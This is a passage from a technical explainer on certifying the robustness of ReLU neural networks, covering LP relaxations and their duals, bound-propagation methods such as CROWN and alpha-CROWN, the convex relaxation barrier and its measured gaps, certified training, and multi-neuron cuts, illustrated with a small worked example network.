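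### The dual of the triangle program

Take one unstable neuron, write s = u/(u − l) for the slope of its triangle's upper side, and suppose that h has coefficient a in the expression to be minimised. Give each side of the triangle a non-negative multiplier: μ for h ≥ 0, τ for h ≥ z and λ for h ≤ s(z − l). If μ + τ − λ = a, then

a·h = μh + τh − λh ≥ τz − λs(z − l).

The right-hand side no longer contains h. The verifier can do this for every neuron in the last hidden layer, replace each z with its weighted sum, and repeat for the earlier layers. This leaves a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the box is easy to compute. That minimum is a lower bound on the output for every permitted choice of multipliers. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that give the highest bound. For a linear program with a finite minimum, the best dual bound equals that minimum.

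Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived this dual and simplified it. As long as z stays between l and u, there is nothing to gain from using the upper side and a lower side of the same triangle together. Adding an amount t to both multipliers changes the right-hand side by t times the height of the lower side minus that of the upper side, which is never positive. Two cases remain:

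- If a < 0, then λ = −a and a·h ≥ as(z − l). The verifier replaces h with the upper side of the triangle.
- If a ≥ 0, then λ = 0 and the verifier can divide a between μ and τ. Setting τ = αa, with α between 0 and 1, gives a·h ≥ αaz. The verifier replaces h with a line of slope α through the origin.

The only free choice is one slope α for each unstable neuron with a positive coefficient.

### One pass backwards

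For given slopes, the whole bound takes five steps:

1. Start with the output's weights as the coefficients of the last hidden layer's h, and the output's bias as the constant.
2. Replace each a·h with a line in z. An active neuron gives az, an inactive one gives 0, and an unstable one gives αaz or as(z − l), depending on the sign of a.
3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus its bias. This multiplies the coefficients by the transpose of the weight matrix and adds to the constant.
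4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. For a box of radius ε around x⁰, evaluate the linear function at x⁰ and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Wong and Kolter point out that this computation closely resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. Backpropagation also multiplies by the transposed weight matrices, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. At an unstable neuron, the bound computation instead multiplies by s or α, and it adds a constant when it uses the upper side.

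In the running network, y = x1 + 2 − h1 − h2. Since h1 and h2 have negative coefficients, we replace them with their upper bounds, (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. The terms on the right cancel, leaving y ≥ 0, the same bound as the linear program.

Linear bound propagation, also called back-substitution, derives the same calculation without duality by substituting linear bounds into the network until the bound depends only on the input. Salman and colleagues show that the two derivations lead to the same algorithms. Wong and Kolter's pass becomes Fast-Lin when α = s, and CROWN when α follows CROWN's rule.

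### What a pass costs

A backward pass from the output uses each weight about once. For the dense MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, this takes about 2.4 million multiplications per rival class, or 22 million for all nine rival classes.

Bounding the hidden neurons takes far more computation, because each bound needs its own pass through all the earlier layers. In this network, two passes for each neuron after the first layer add up to about 10 billion multiplications. Because every layer needs passes through all the layers before it, the running time grows with the square of the depth, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* notes. But the passes for one layer are ordinary matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do together in a fraction of a second.

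Wong and Kolter fix α = s in practice. The factor at each neuron then doesn't depend on the sign of its coefficient, so every objective can use the same factors, and one set of coefficients gives both l and u. But they still call the computation of hidden bounds the part of their method that scales worst, because it needs one pass for every input dimension and another for every unstable neuron. They considered this completely infeasible for images as large as those in the ImageNet photograph collection.

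The bound was developed for training, where it has to be computed again at every step. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST this way took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test images. At ε = 0.1, an attack raised the error to 4.11%, and the bound guaranteed that no attack could raise it above 5.82%. For a normally trained network, the bound certified no images. Most of those images were not robust, since the attack fooled the network on 81.68% of them, but the bound also failed on the rest.

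The triangle relaxation can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. In a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, Wong and Kolter found that one output ranged over [1.81, 1.85]. The triangle relaxation came close to this range, but interval arithmetic applied layer by layer gave [−11.68, 13.47].

### Fixed rules for the slope

The lower bound on y did not involve any α. The upper bound does. To find it, the verifier minimises h1 + h2 − x1, because y = 2 − (h1 + h2 − x1). Both coefficients of h are now positive, and the substitution gives

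h1 + h2 − x1 ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) − x1 = (α1 + α2 − 1)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2.

The minimum of this over the square is

−|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

If each slope is 0 or 1, all four combinations give −1, so y ≤ 3. Setting both slopes to ½ gives 0, so y ≤ 2, which is both the LP's value and the true maximum.

Fast-Lin always uses α = s, while CROWN and DeepPoly use whichever of 0 and 1 gives the smaller area between the two lines. The table compares their lower bounds in three cases. In the first two, the quantity being bounded is the output of a single neuron whose z takes every value between its bounds.

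| Quantity | Range of each z | True minimum | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | [−2, 0.5] | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| h | [−0.5, 2] | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| h1 + h2 − x1 | [−2, 2] | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Neither rule is always better, although Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly can achieve better verification results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Both rules use only a neuron's own l and u, but the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses h. The best slope is 0 in the first two rows and ½ in the third, where only a slope of ½ makes the lines for h1 and h2 cancel x1 and x2.

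Salman and colleagues compared fixed slopes with the full linear programming procedure on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1. When the network was trained on adversarial examples, the pass with α = s left 71.34% of test images uncertified and the full procedure left 61.59%, so the LPs certified about a third more images. When it was trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, the figures were 18.32% and 17.24%, a difference of only about one percentage point. These differences include the effect of the hidden bounds, which the full procedure also computed with LPs.

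### Tuning the slopes

Since every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can adjust the slopes to improve the bound. The bound is computed by multiplication and addition, so standard deep-learning software can calculate how it changes with each slope. The verifier moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound and resets any that leave the interval from 0 to 1. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this method, called α-CROWN.

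For the upper bound on y, suppose both slopes start at 0, where the formula gives −1. Raising both to 0.25 gives −0.5, or y ≤ 2.5. Raising them to 0.5 gives 0, or y ≤ 2. The bound is sound at every step, so the verifier could have stopped after any of them.

*Fast and Complete* used this method inside a complete verifier and reported that it ran up to five times faster than the best verifiers of the time. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) later added multipliers for the conditions that branch and bound imposes on individual neurons.

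With the best slopes, the backward pass gives the LP's minimum, provided that three conditions hold.

The first is that both methods use the same l and u for every hidden neuron.

The second is that the ascent finds the best slopes. It may not find them in a deep network, because slopes in different layers multiply each other. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out that Wong and Kolter's form of the dual turns a convex problem into a non-convex one.

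Third, the hidden bounds must not be tighter than the relaxation of the earlier layers implies. Otherwise the argument against using both sides of a triangle fails. Suppose neuron 6 has z6 = y − 1.5 and an exact solver has found its true range, [−0.5, 0.5]. Its triangle requires h6 ≥ 0 and h6 ≤ (z6 + 0.5)/2, which together force z6 ≥ −0.5 and so y ≥ 1. If the output is h5, the active neuron that computes y, an LP containing both neurons gives a lower bound of 1, but the backward pass from h5 does not go through neuron 6 and gives 0. Bounds from interval arithmetic, linear bound propagation or the layer-by-layer LPs do not cause this problem, because they already hold throughout the relaxation of the earlier layers.

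### How tuning can beat an LP with fixed bounds

The slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons, because the verifier computes each l and u with a separate backward pass. An LP solver works with fixed triangles, but a verifier can shrink them by tuning the slopes used in these passes.

Suppose the output is −h6, with z6 = y − 1.5 as before. The largest true value of y is 2, so the true minimum of the output is −0.5. The table shows how the slopes used to compute neuron 6's upper bound affect the LP.

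| Slopes behind u6 | Bounds on y | Bounds on z6 | Upper side | Minimum of −h6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | [0, 3] | [−1.5, 1.5] | h6 ≤ y/2 | −1 |
| ½ | [0, 2] | [−1.5, 0.5] | h6 ≤ y/4 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the LP solver finds that y cannot exceed 2, but it still has to use the upper side it was given. In the second row, a backward pass with slopes of ½ reaches −0.5 without a solver, which is a better bound than an exact LP solution built on the first row's bounds.

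Tuning the slopes is faster than the full procedure, in which LPs also compute the hidden bounds, but it can't give a tighter final bound. Each hidden bound from an LP is at least as tight as any choice of slopes can make it, and narrowing a neuron's input range never enlarges its triangle.

Separate slopes for every bound can take up a lot of memory. If every neuron in the dense network were unstable, the two bounds on each hidden neuron would require 18 million slopes in total, compared with 40,500 for the nine margins. A verifier can save memory by sharing slopes between neurons, but this loosens the bounds.

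### Optimised relaxations since 2025

Slope tuning started with the ReLU, but many current networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* extends it to these. For an activation function f and a chosen slope m, the method computes the offset

b = the maximum of f(z) − mz for z between l and u.

For any slope m, the line mz + b then lies on or above f throughout the interval. Replacing the maximum with the minimum gives a line that lies on or below f. For the ReLU and any m between 0 and 1, the lower offset is 0, which gives the familiar line αz. When f has no convenient formula for the maximum, the method first encloses f between piecewise-linear functions and uses those instead. It does this once, before tuning starts, because finding a new sound line at every step would take too long.

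The paper reports that the method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing tools. The method also needed only 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. That maximum gain of 7.8 times is for general activation functions, so it does not imply a similar gain for ReLU networks.

Slopes can do more than raise a worst-case bound. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) tune them to enlarge a region of inputs that provably lead to a given output. The volume of that region shows how much of the input space satisfies a property, even when some inputs violate it.

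Other recent work concerns scale. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that bounds tens of thousands of small input regions at once on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads bound propagation over several graphics processors.

### The dual of the exact problem

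The methods so far relax each ReLU to a triangle or a pair of lines and then bound the relaxed problem. Dvijotham and colleagues instead take the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact ReLU. One might expect this to give a better bound than the triangle.

In the running network, let each ReLU have its own copy of its pre-activation, z1 or z2, and put prices p1 and p2 on any disagreement with the values computed from the input:

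y = 2 + [x1 − p1(x1 + x2) − p2(x1 − x2)] + [p1z1 − max(0, z1)] + [p2z2 − max(0, z2)].

When the copies agree with the input, the multiplier terms cancel. The dual drops the requirement that they agree and minimises each bracket separately, with z1 and z2 anywhere in [−2, 2]. Combinations that do agree are still allowed, so the sum is a valid lower bound for any multipliers, positive or negative.

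The first bracket has a minimum of −|1 − p1 − p2| − |p1 − p2|. A ReLU bracket is linear except for a bend at zero, so its minimum is at −2, 0 or 2 and equals the smallest of −2p, 0 and 2p − 2. With p1 and p2 both at ½, the total is 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0. No other values of p1 and p2 give a higher total, because the first bracket's minimum never exceeds 0 and neither ReLU bracket's minimum exceeds −1.

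The answer is again 0, the LP's minimum, even though the calculation used the exact ReLU. A ReLU bracket is linear in z and h, and a linear function reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner. All three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so minimising over the graph gives the same result as minimising over the triangle.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's LP. Salman and colleagues extend this result to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows. They also prove that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. The minimum of the triangle LP, the best bound from its dual, and the best bound from the dual of the exact problem are therefore equal. Salman and colleagues call this common limit a convex relaxation barrier. For given hidden bounds, a better algorithm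 for computing any of the three can reach the limit faster but cannot produce a tighter bound.

The dual of the exact problem still has practical advantages. Its bound is a concave function of the dual variables, so any local maximum is also the global one, and the dual variables need no constraints. The dual also allows input regions that are not convex, as long as linear functions are easy to minimise over them. For example, an attacker might be able to change only k pixels, each by at most ε. The input term of the bound is then minimised by changing the k pixels that lower it most.

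### Prices on disagreement

The remaining task is to find good prices. If both start at zero, the bound on the running network is −3, the same as from interval arithmetic. The input bracket is smallest at x1 = −1. With x2 = 0, this gives −1 for each pre-activation, but each ReLU bracket prefers z = 2. The disagreement of 3 shows how fast the bound rises with each price. Moving each price by 0.1 times the disagreement gives the following:

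| Both prices | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 0.3 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 |

The multipliers have now passed their best value of 0.5, so the difference changes sign, and another step of the same size would take them back to 0.3. If the steps shrink, the multipliers settle near 0.5, where the bound is 0. This method is supergradient ascent, the version of gradient ascent for concave functions with kinks.

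In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) use a similar scheme for deep networks. Dvijotham and colleagues assign separate Lagrange multipliers to the affine equations and the ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues instead keep each layer's ReLUs together with the affine map that follows them, replace the ReLUs with triangles, and assign multipliers only to the differences between the copies of each pre-activation. Each subproblem is still easy to minimise, and there are fewer multipliers to optimise. Bunel and colleagues prove that their bounds are at least as tight as those of the earlier dual methods. The best possible bound is still the LP's, so the improvement is in the bounds obtained before the optimisation converges.

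Each step uses operations like a forward or backward pass through the network and can exploit the repeated weights of convolutional layers. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* that such solvers can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel, as well as many branch-and-bound subproblems.

Supergradient ascent can be slow near the best Lagrange multipliers, where the bound has kinks. Bunel and colleagues therefore also offer a proximal method, which penalises large moves away from the current solution. DeepSplit, a verifier from 2021, uses a related technique called operator splitting. It adds the squared difference between copies of the same variable to the objective and updates one group of variables at a time, then the multipliers. The squared term draws the copies together and makes the steps more stable, and each update is still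 simple enough to run on a graphics processor.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* reports that the methods of Dvijotham and colleagues and of Bunel and colleagues both come very close to the LP's optimum in a fraction of the time that off-the-shelf solvers need (such comparisons usually use Gurobi). This makes sense because a general solver also works to find exact values for every z and h, which the verifier does not need.

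Lagrange multipliers can give a tighter bound than the triangle LP only if the subproblems contain more than one neuron. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) divide a deep network into many two-layer networks and describe the inputs to each by a zonotope, which keeps some of the dependence between neurons. They report bounds that are tighter and faster to compute than those from linear programming.

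In the running network, z1 and z2 can together take only values with |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which form a diamond inside the square that their separate ranges allow. With both multipliers at ½, the two ReLU brackets add up to −(|z1| + |z2|)/2. Minimising each bracket separately over the square gives a total of −2, while minimising their sum over the diamond gives −1. Using the diamond therefore raises the lower bound on y from 0 to 1, which is the true minimum.

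## How far is the best triangle bound from the truth?

For the network in our running example, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 on the output, while the true minimum is 1. A hand-made example can't show how large such gaps are in trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured them in 2019 by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron as well as for the output, so their results show how loose the relaxation itself is, rather than a quick approximation to it.

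### Three verifiers, an attack and an exact solver

The experiment compared three verifiers, all of which relax each ReLU separately:

- LP-ALL uses linear programs both for the bounds on hidden neurons and for the final margins. This is the full procedure that Li and colleagues call LP-FULL.
- LP-LAST takes the hidden bounds from Wong and Kolter's backward pass and uses linear programs only for the margins.
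- LP-GREEDY uses the backward pass for everything and solves no linear programs.

Salman and colleagues first measured the robust error, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies, either as given or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, because every misclassification it finds is real. A verifier gives an upper bound, because every image it certifies is safe. The exact solver, MIPVerify, gives both bounds. They coincide if it finishes on every image, but it often reached its time limit of 3,600 seconds.

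The networks classified MNIST digits, and most had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Salman and colleagues trained some normally, some on adversarial examples and some on Wong and Kolter's bound (labelled "relaxation" in the table). For the last two methods, they trained a separate network for each ε. The normal rows all describe the same network.

| Training | Hidden layers | ε | Test error | Attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
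|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial | 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| Normal | 2 × 100 | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 2 × 100 | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
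| Relaxation | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Relaxation | 2 × 100 | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Relaxation | 2 × 100 | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL certifies 38% of the test images. Between 66% and 84% are robust, so LP-ALL certifies only about half of the robust images (46% to 59%). Solving all the linear programs instead of none closed between 18% and 26% of the gap between the share of images LP-GREEDY certifies and the share that is robust.

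The result is very different for the network trained on the relaxation at the same ε, where LP-ALL certifies 97% of the robust images and LP-GREEDY certifies 95%. For the networks at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, LP-ALL closes 78% and 95% of the gap left by LP-GREEDY. But these networks misclassify 16% and 39% of unaltered images, and Salman and colleagues consider the extra tightness less useful there.

For the normal network at ε = 0.05, the exact solver left so many images undecided that LP-ALL's figure could be anywhere from 4 to 45 percentage points too high.

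### How large a region each verifier can certify

A second experiment measured the largest ε at which each verifier could certify an image and the smallest ε at which the attack could fool the network. The true limit lies between the two. The experiment covered more networks, including convolutional ones and dense ones with nine hidden layers, but only ten images from each dataset. The table gives average radii for some of the MNIST networks, in thousandths of the brightness range.

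| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | adversarial | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| 9 × 100 | adversarial | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 94.6 |
| 9 × 500 | adversarial | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 |
| Small convolutional | normal | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 73.4 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 155.2 |
| Small convolutional | relaxation | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |

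On MNIST, the attack's radii were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for normally and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the relaxation. For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues give a ratio of 1.5 to 2 for all the networks, although the median gaps they list for LP-ALL correspond to ratios of about 1.3 to 2.1.

Training on the relaxation did not reliably narrow the gap on CIFAR-10. For the small convolutional network, LP-ALL's median radius fell 43% short of the attack's after training on the relaxation, compared with 25% after adversarial training. Both radii were larger in the network trained on the relaxation, but the difference was greater for the attack's. In untrained networks with random weights, the attack's radius was about 1.7 to 4 times LP-ALL's.

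Part of the gap may come from the attack, since a stronger one might have found smaller radii. That part is probably small, at least for the networks in the first table, because the attack missed only 1 to 3 percentage points of the true error in the three rows where the exact solver finished. The gap is also uncertain because the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL was precise only to 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. In the last row of the second table, for example, the increase from 153.2 to 160.8 is a single 5% step of the search. The true improvement could be somewhat larger than the reported one, but not by enough to reach the attack's radius.

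Salman and colleagues conclude that methods that relax each neuron separately face an inherent barrier to tight verification. For the networks they tested, a faster solver would not help much, because LP-ALL already computes the tightest bounds that separate triangles allow when hidden bounds are computed layer by layer. A verifier could improve on it only by using more information, such as the property being verified, which Planet uses. It is less certain how far the conclusion extends to other networks, because the comparison with an exact solver covers only small MNIST networks and the results depend heavily on how each network was trained.

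### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness, and small examples can isolate each of them.

**Each unstable neuron adds some error.** This can happen even when the layer has only one unstable neuron and no later layer follows. For example, neuron 1 of the running network has z1 = x1 + x2. Suppose the output is −h1 − x1 + x2, where active neurons carry the last two terms. The true minimum over the square is −2. But at the input (1, −1), z1 = 0 and the triangle allows h1 = 1, which gives an output of −3.

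**The triangles are built as if the pre-activations of a layer ranged over a box.** In the running network, z1 and z2 never reach 2 together, but the triangles don't reflect this, so they allow h1 = h2 = 1 at the input (0, 0). The linear program contains the equations that link z1 and z2 to the inputs, but no constraint that links h1 to h2 directly.

**Errors compound from layer to layer.** We can extend the example with neuron 5, where z5 = y, and neuron 7, where z7 = y − 0.5, and make h5 − h7 the new output. Since y is at least 1, both neurons are always active and the output is 0.5 at every input. But the linear programs only bound y to [0, 2], so z7 gets the bounds [−0.5, 1.5] and neuron 7 is treated as unstable. The upper side of its triangle is h7 ≤ 0.75y, so the relaxed output can be as low as y − 0.75y, which is 0 when y = 0. With the true lower bound on z7, the program would have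 used h7 = z7 and returned exactly 0.5.

The measurements suggest that all of these matter in trained networks. The adversarially trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons has exact bounds on its hidden neurons, so errors can't compound across layers. LP-ALL still overestimates the network's robust error by at least 29 percentage points. Compounding seems to add to the error in deeper networks. Among adversarially trained networks with layers of 100 neurons, LP-ALL's median radius was 33% smaller than the attack's with two hidden layers and 64% smaller with nine.

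In the adversarially trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, solving linear programs only for the final layer (LP-LAST) increased the average certified radius by 6%, and solving them for the hidden bounds as well (LP-ALL) increased it by a further 30%. With two layers of 100 neurons, LP-ALL and LP-LAST did not differ measurably.

Wider networks also had larger gaps. In a family of normally trained convolutional networks, the median shortfall rose from 53% to 69% as the width increased eightfold. This may be because wider layers have more neurons that can be unstable, but Salman and colleagues did not report how many were unstable.

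### What a single-neuron relaxation can analyse exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, and the triangle may be exact for one and loose for another. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied whether it is always possible to choose a network that avoids the gap. They call an analysis precise if, for every box of inputs, the computed lower and upper bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum. For a given function, they look for at least one finite ReLU network that computes it and has a precise analysis.

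The absolute value of x is a simple one-input example. The table gives bounds for two networks that compute it. The true range on [−1, 1] is [0, 1].

| Network | Intervals | One lower line, slope 0 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2·max(0, x) − x | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

Interval arithmetic fails on both networks. Baader and colleagues cite a result of Mirman and others that no other finite network would give interval arithmetic exact bounds on every box either. The triangle works for both networks, while a single lower line of slope 0 works for only one.

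This generalises to every convex function of one input with n linear pieces. Such a function has n − 1 bends, and a network can reproduce each bend with one ReLU that is active either to the left or to the right of it, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible networks. The triangle is precise for all of them, because the convex hull of a sum of convex functions of one variable is the sum of their hulls. If the lower slope is instead fixed at 0, the analysis is precise for exactly one network with a single layer of ReLUs and no separate linear term.

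For functions that always rise or always fall, even interval arithmetic is precise in a suitable network. Baader and colleagues leave open whether the triangle can be precise for one-input functions that bend upward in some places and downward in others. A relaxation that treats all the neurons in a layer together can be precise for these functions with a single layer.

With two inputs, the triangle already fails for the larger of two numbers, max(x1, x2). Its exact range over a box is trivial to find, since the function never falls when an input rises: the minimum is at the lower corner and the maximum at the upper one. A network can also compute it with one ReLU, as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], then x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle gives

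max(x1, x2) ≤ x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2.

At (1, 1) this upper bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network avoids the problem:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line x1 = x2 there must therefore be a small square in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line.
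2. Inside this square, a network with a single ReLU, max(0, x1 − x2), and a linear term can replace the whole network. The triangle analysis of the replacement is at least as tight as that of the original.
3. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is x2 + max(0, x1 − x2).
4. The triangle bound for that network is too high, as the calculation above shows. Shifting and shrinking the square changes the size of the error but does not remove it.

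The limit applies to maxima built from ReLUs, not to max-pooling nodes, which a verifier can relax directly.

The theorem rules out bounds that are exact on every box, but the error it guarantees may be tiny. On a square of side δ centred on the line x1 = x2, the bound for the single-ReLU network is too high by δ/2. An earlier result that Baader and colleagues cite shows that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some network approximates the function so that its interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance. But the required width can grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks, and the proof does not give a practical way to train such a network. The theorem shows that better weights cannot entirely remove the error for some very simple functions, but it does not explain the size of the gaps that Salman and colleagues measured.

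### Training networks to suit the relaxation

If a developer can choose the weights, a loose relaxation may not matter much, because training can favour networks for which the relaxation is tight. Salman and colleagues acknowledge this. In their experiment at ε = 0.1, the network trained on the relaxation had a robust error of 14.45%, compared with at least 16.25% for an adversarially trained network of the same size. The network trained on the relaxation was therefore both easier to verify and actually more robust, although its test error was higher, at 4.09% compared with 3.33%.

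Adversarial training alone usually does not make a network easy to certify. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3. An attack failed on 91.0% of test images, but the best of five relaxations certified only 11.9%. Training the same architecture to maximise a certified bound made between 69.8% and 86.8% of images certifiable, depending on the relaxation.

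Training on a certified bound doesn't help verify an existing network that was trained for accuracy alone. Someone has to retrain the network, accept any loss of accuracy, and choose which relaxation to train with.

### Tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained a network with each of the five relaxations and certified it with the same relaxation. They measured tightness separately, using the share of images each relaxation could certify on a normally trained MNIST network as ε increased. A higher score means a tighter relaxation. The last two columns give the share of test images certified after training.

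| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Intervals with substitution | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Intervals for hidden neurons, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (also Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

For the convolutional networks, intervals, the loosest relaxation, produced the best result on both datasets. On a dense network for a dataset of clothing images, combining intervals with CROWN was slightly better than using intervals alone. The comparison does not include the full triangle program, so whether training with it would produce better or worse networks is untested here.

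Tightness itself cannot be the cause. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies at least as many images with any given weights, including the weights that are best for the looser relaxation. A perfect training algorithm would therefore never do worse with the tighter relaxation. Intervals with substitution are always at least as tight as plain intervals, but they produced a worse network, so the training algorithm must have failed to find better weights.

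Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds. One is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN, for example, switches the slope of a neuron's lower line from 0 to 1 when u exceeds −l. Suppose a neuron has z = x + w, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a trainable bias, and the output is h + 1. At w = 0, CROWN uses h ≥ 0, so the lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as w is above 0, CROWN uses h ≥ z and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect this drop.

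Even when bounds change continuously with the weights, they can depend on them in a complicated way. If training shifts the first layer's weights by an amount δ along a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on δ, and later layers combine and divide the results again. The bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a worst-case limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

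They tried modifying the relaxations to remove these problems, but changes that improved one property tended to harm another, and no modified version trained a better network than intervals did. Some training schemes avoid the problem, for instance by combining CROWN's bounds with interval bounds.

The leading training methods in 2024 still started from interval bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes how these methods make the bounds artificially tight during training, which makes them unsound. This is acceptable as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network. The paper proposes smoothing the training loss so that tighter relaxations become usable. Baader and colleagues consider it an open question whether solving the optimisation problem would lead to better networks. Their results for networks with one input variable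 suggest it could, since tighter relaxations are precise for more networks, but the impossibility result for max(x1, x2) limits what any single-neuron relaxation can achieve.

Certified training also fell short of the robustness that seemed achievable based on attacks. Jovanović and colleagues reported that, on the CIFAR-10 leaderboards of the time, the best certified robustness was more than 25 percentage points below the best robustness measured by attacks. In 2024, Baader and colleagues still described the accuracy gap between robust and conventional networks as wide and poorly understood.

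## What can constraints beyond one neuron at a time recover?

The limit that Salman and colleagues measured applies to verifiers that relax each ReLU using only its own pre-activation z. A verifier can get past this limit by adding cuts, which are inequalities that hold for every real run of the network but exclude some points of the relaxation. A cut can link a neuron's output to the individual inputs that make up z, or link several neurons to one another.

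### One extra inequality on the running network

The triangles for neurons 1 and 2 are built for the whole square where z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2. But (z1, z2) stays in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, because z1 + z2 = 2x1 and z1 − z2 = 2x2.

Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, the diamond limits the two outputs together:

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ x1 + 1.

Adding this inequality to the linear program raises the minimum of y = x1 + 2 − h1 − h2 from 0 to its true value of 1. The verifier can now prove y > 0.5, for which it previously had to return "unknown".

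Singh, Ganvir and colleagues use the same two neurons to introduce joint relaxations in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. The triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 5 on h1 + 2h2, and the joint inequality lowers it to 4, the true maximum.

### Relaxing one neuron over all its inputs

A different remedy still treats each neuron separately but keeps track of the inputs to z. Anderson and colleagues described the convex hull of a neuron's inputs and output using one extra variable. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* removes that variable and lists the inequalities directly.

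Suppose the neuron has n inputs, each with its own range, and let l and u be the interval bounds on z. Let dᵢ be the amount by which z changes as input i crosses its range. Let tᵢ, between 0 and 1, be how far input i has moved from the end of its range that makes z smallest. Then z = l + Σ dᵢtᵢ, and the dᵢ add up to u − l. Every valid upper limit of interest has the form

h ≤ Σ cᵢtᵢ, where 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ dᵢ and the cᵢ add up to u.

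The right-hand side is never negative. It is also never below z, because

z = u − Σ dᵢ(1 − tᵢ) ≤ u − Σ cᵢ(1 − tᵢ) = Σ cᵢtᵢ.

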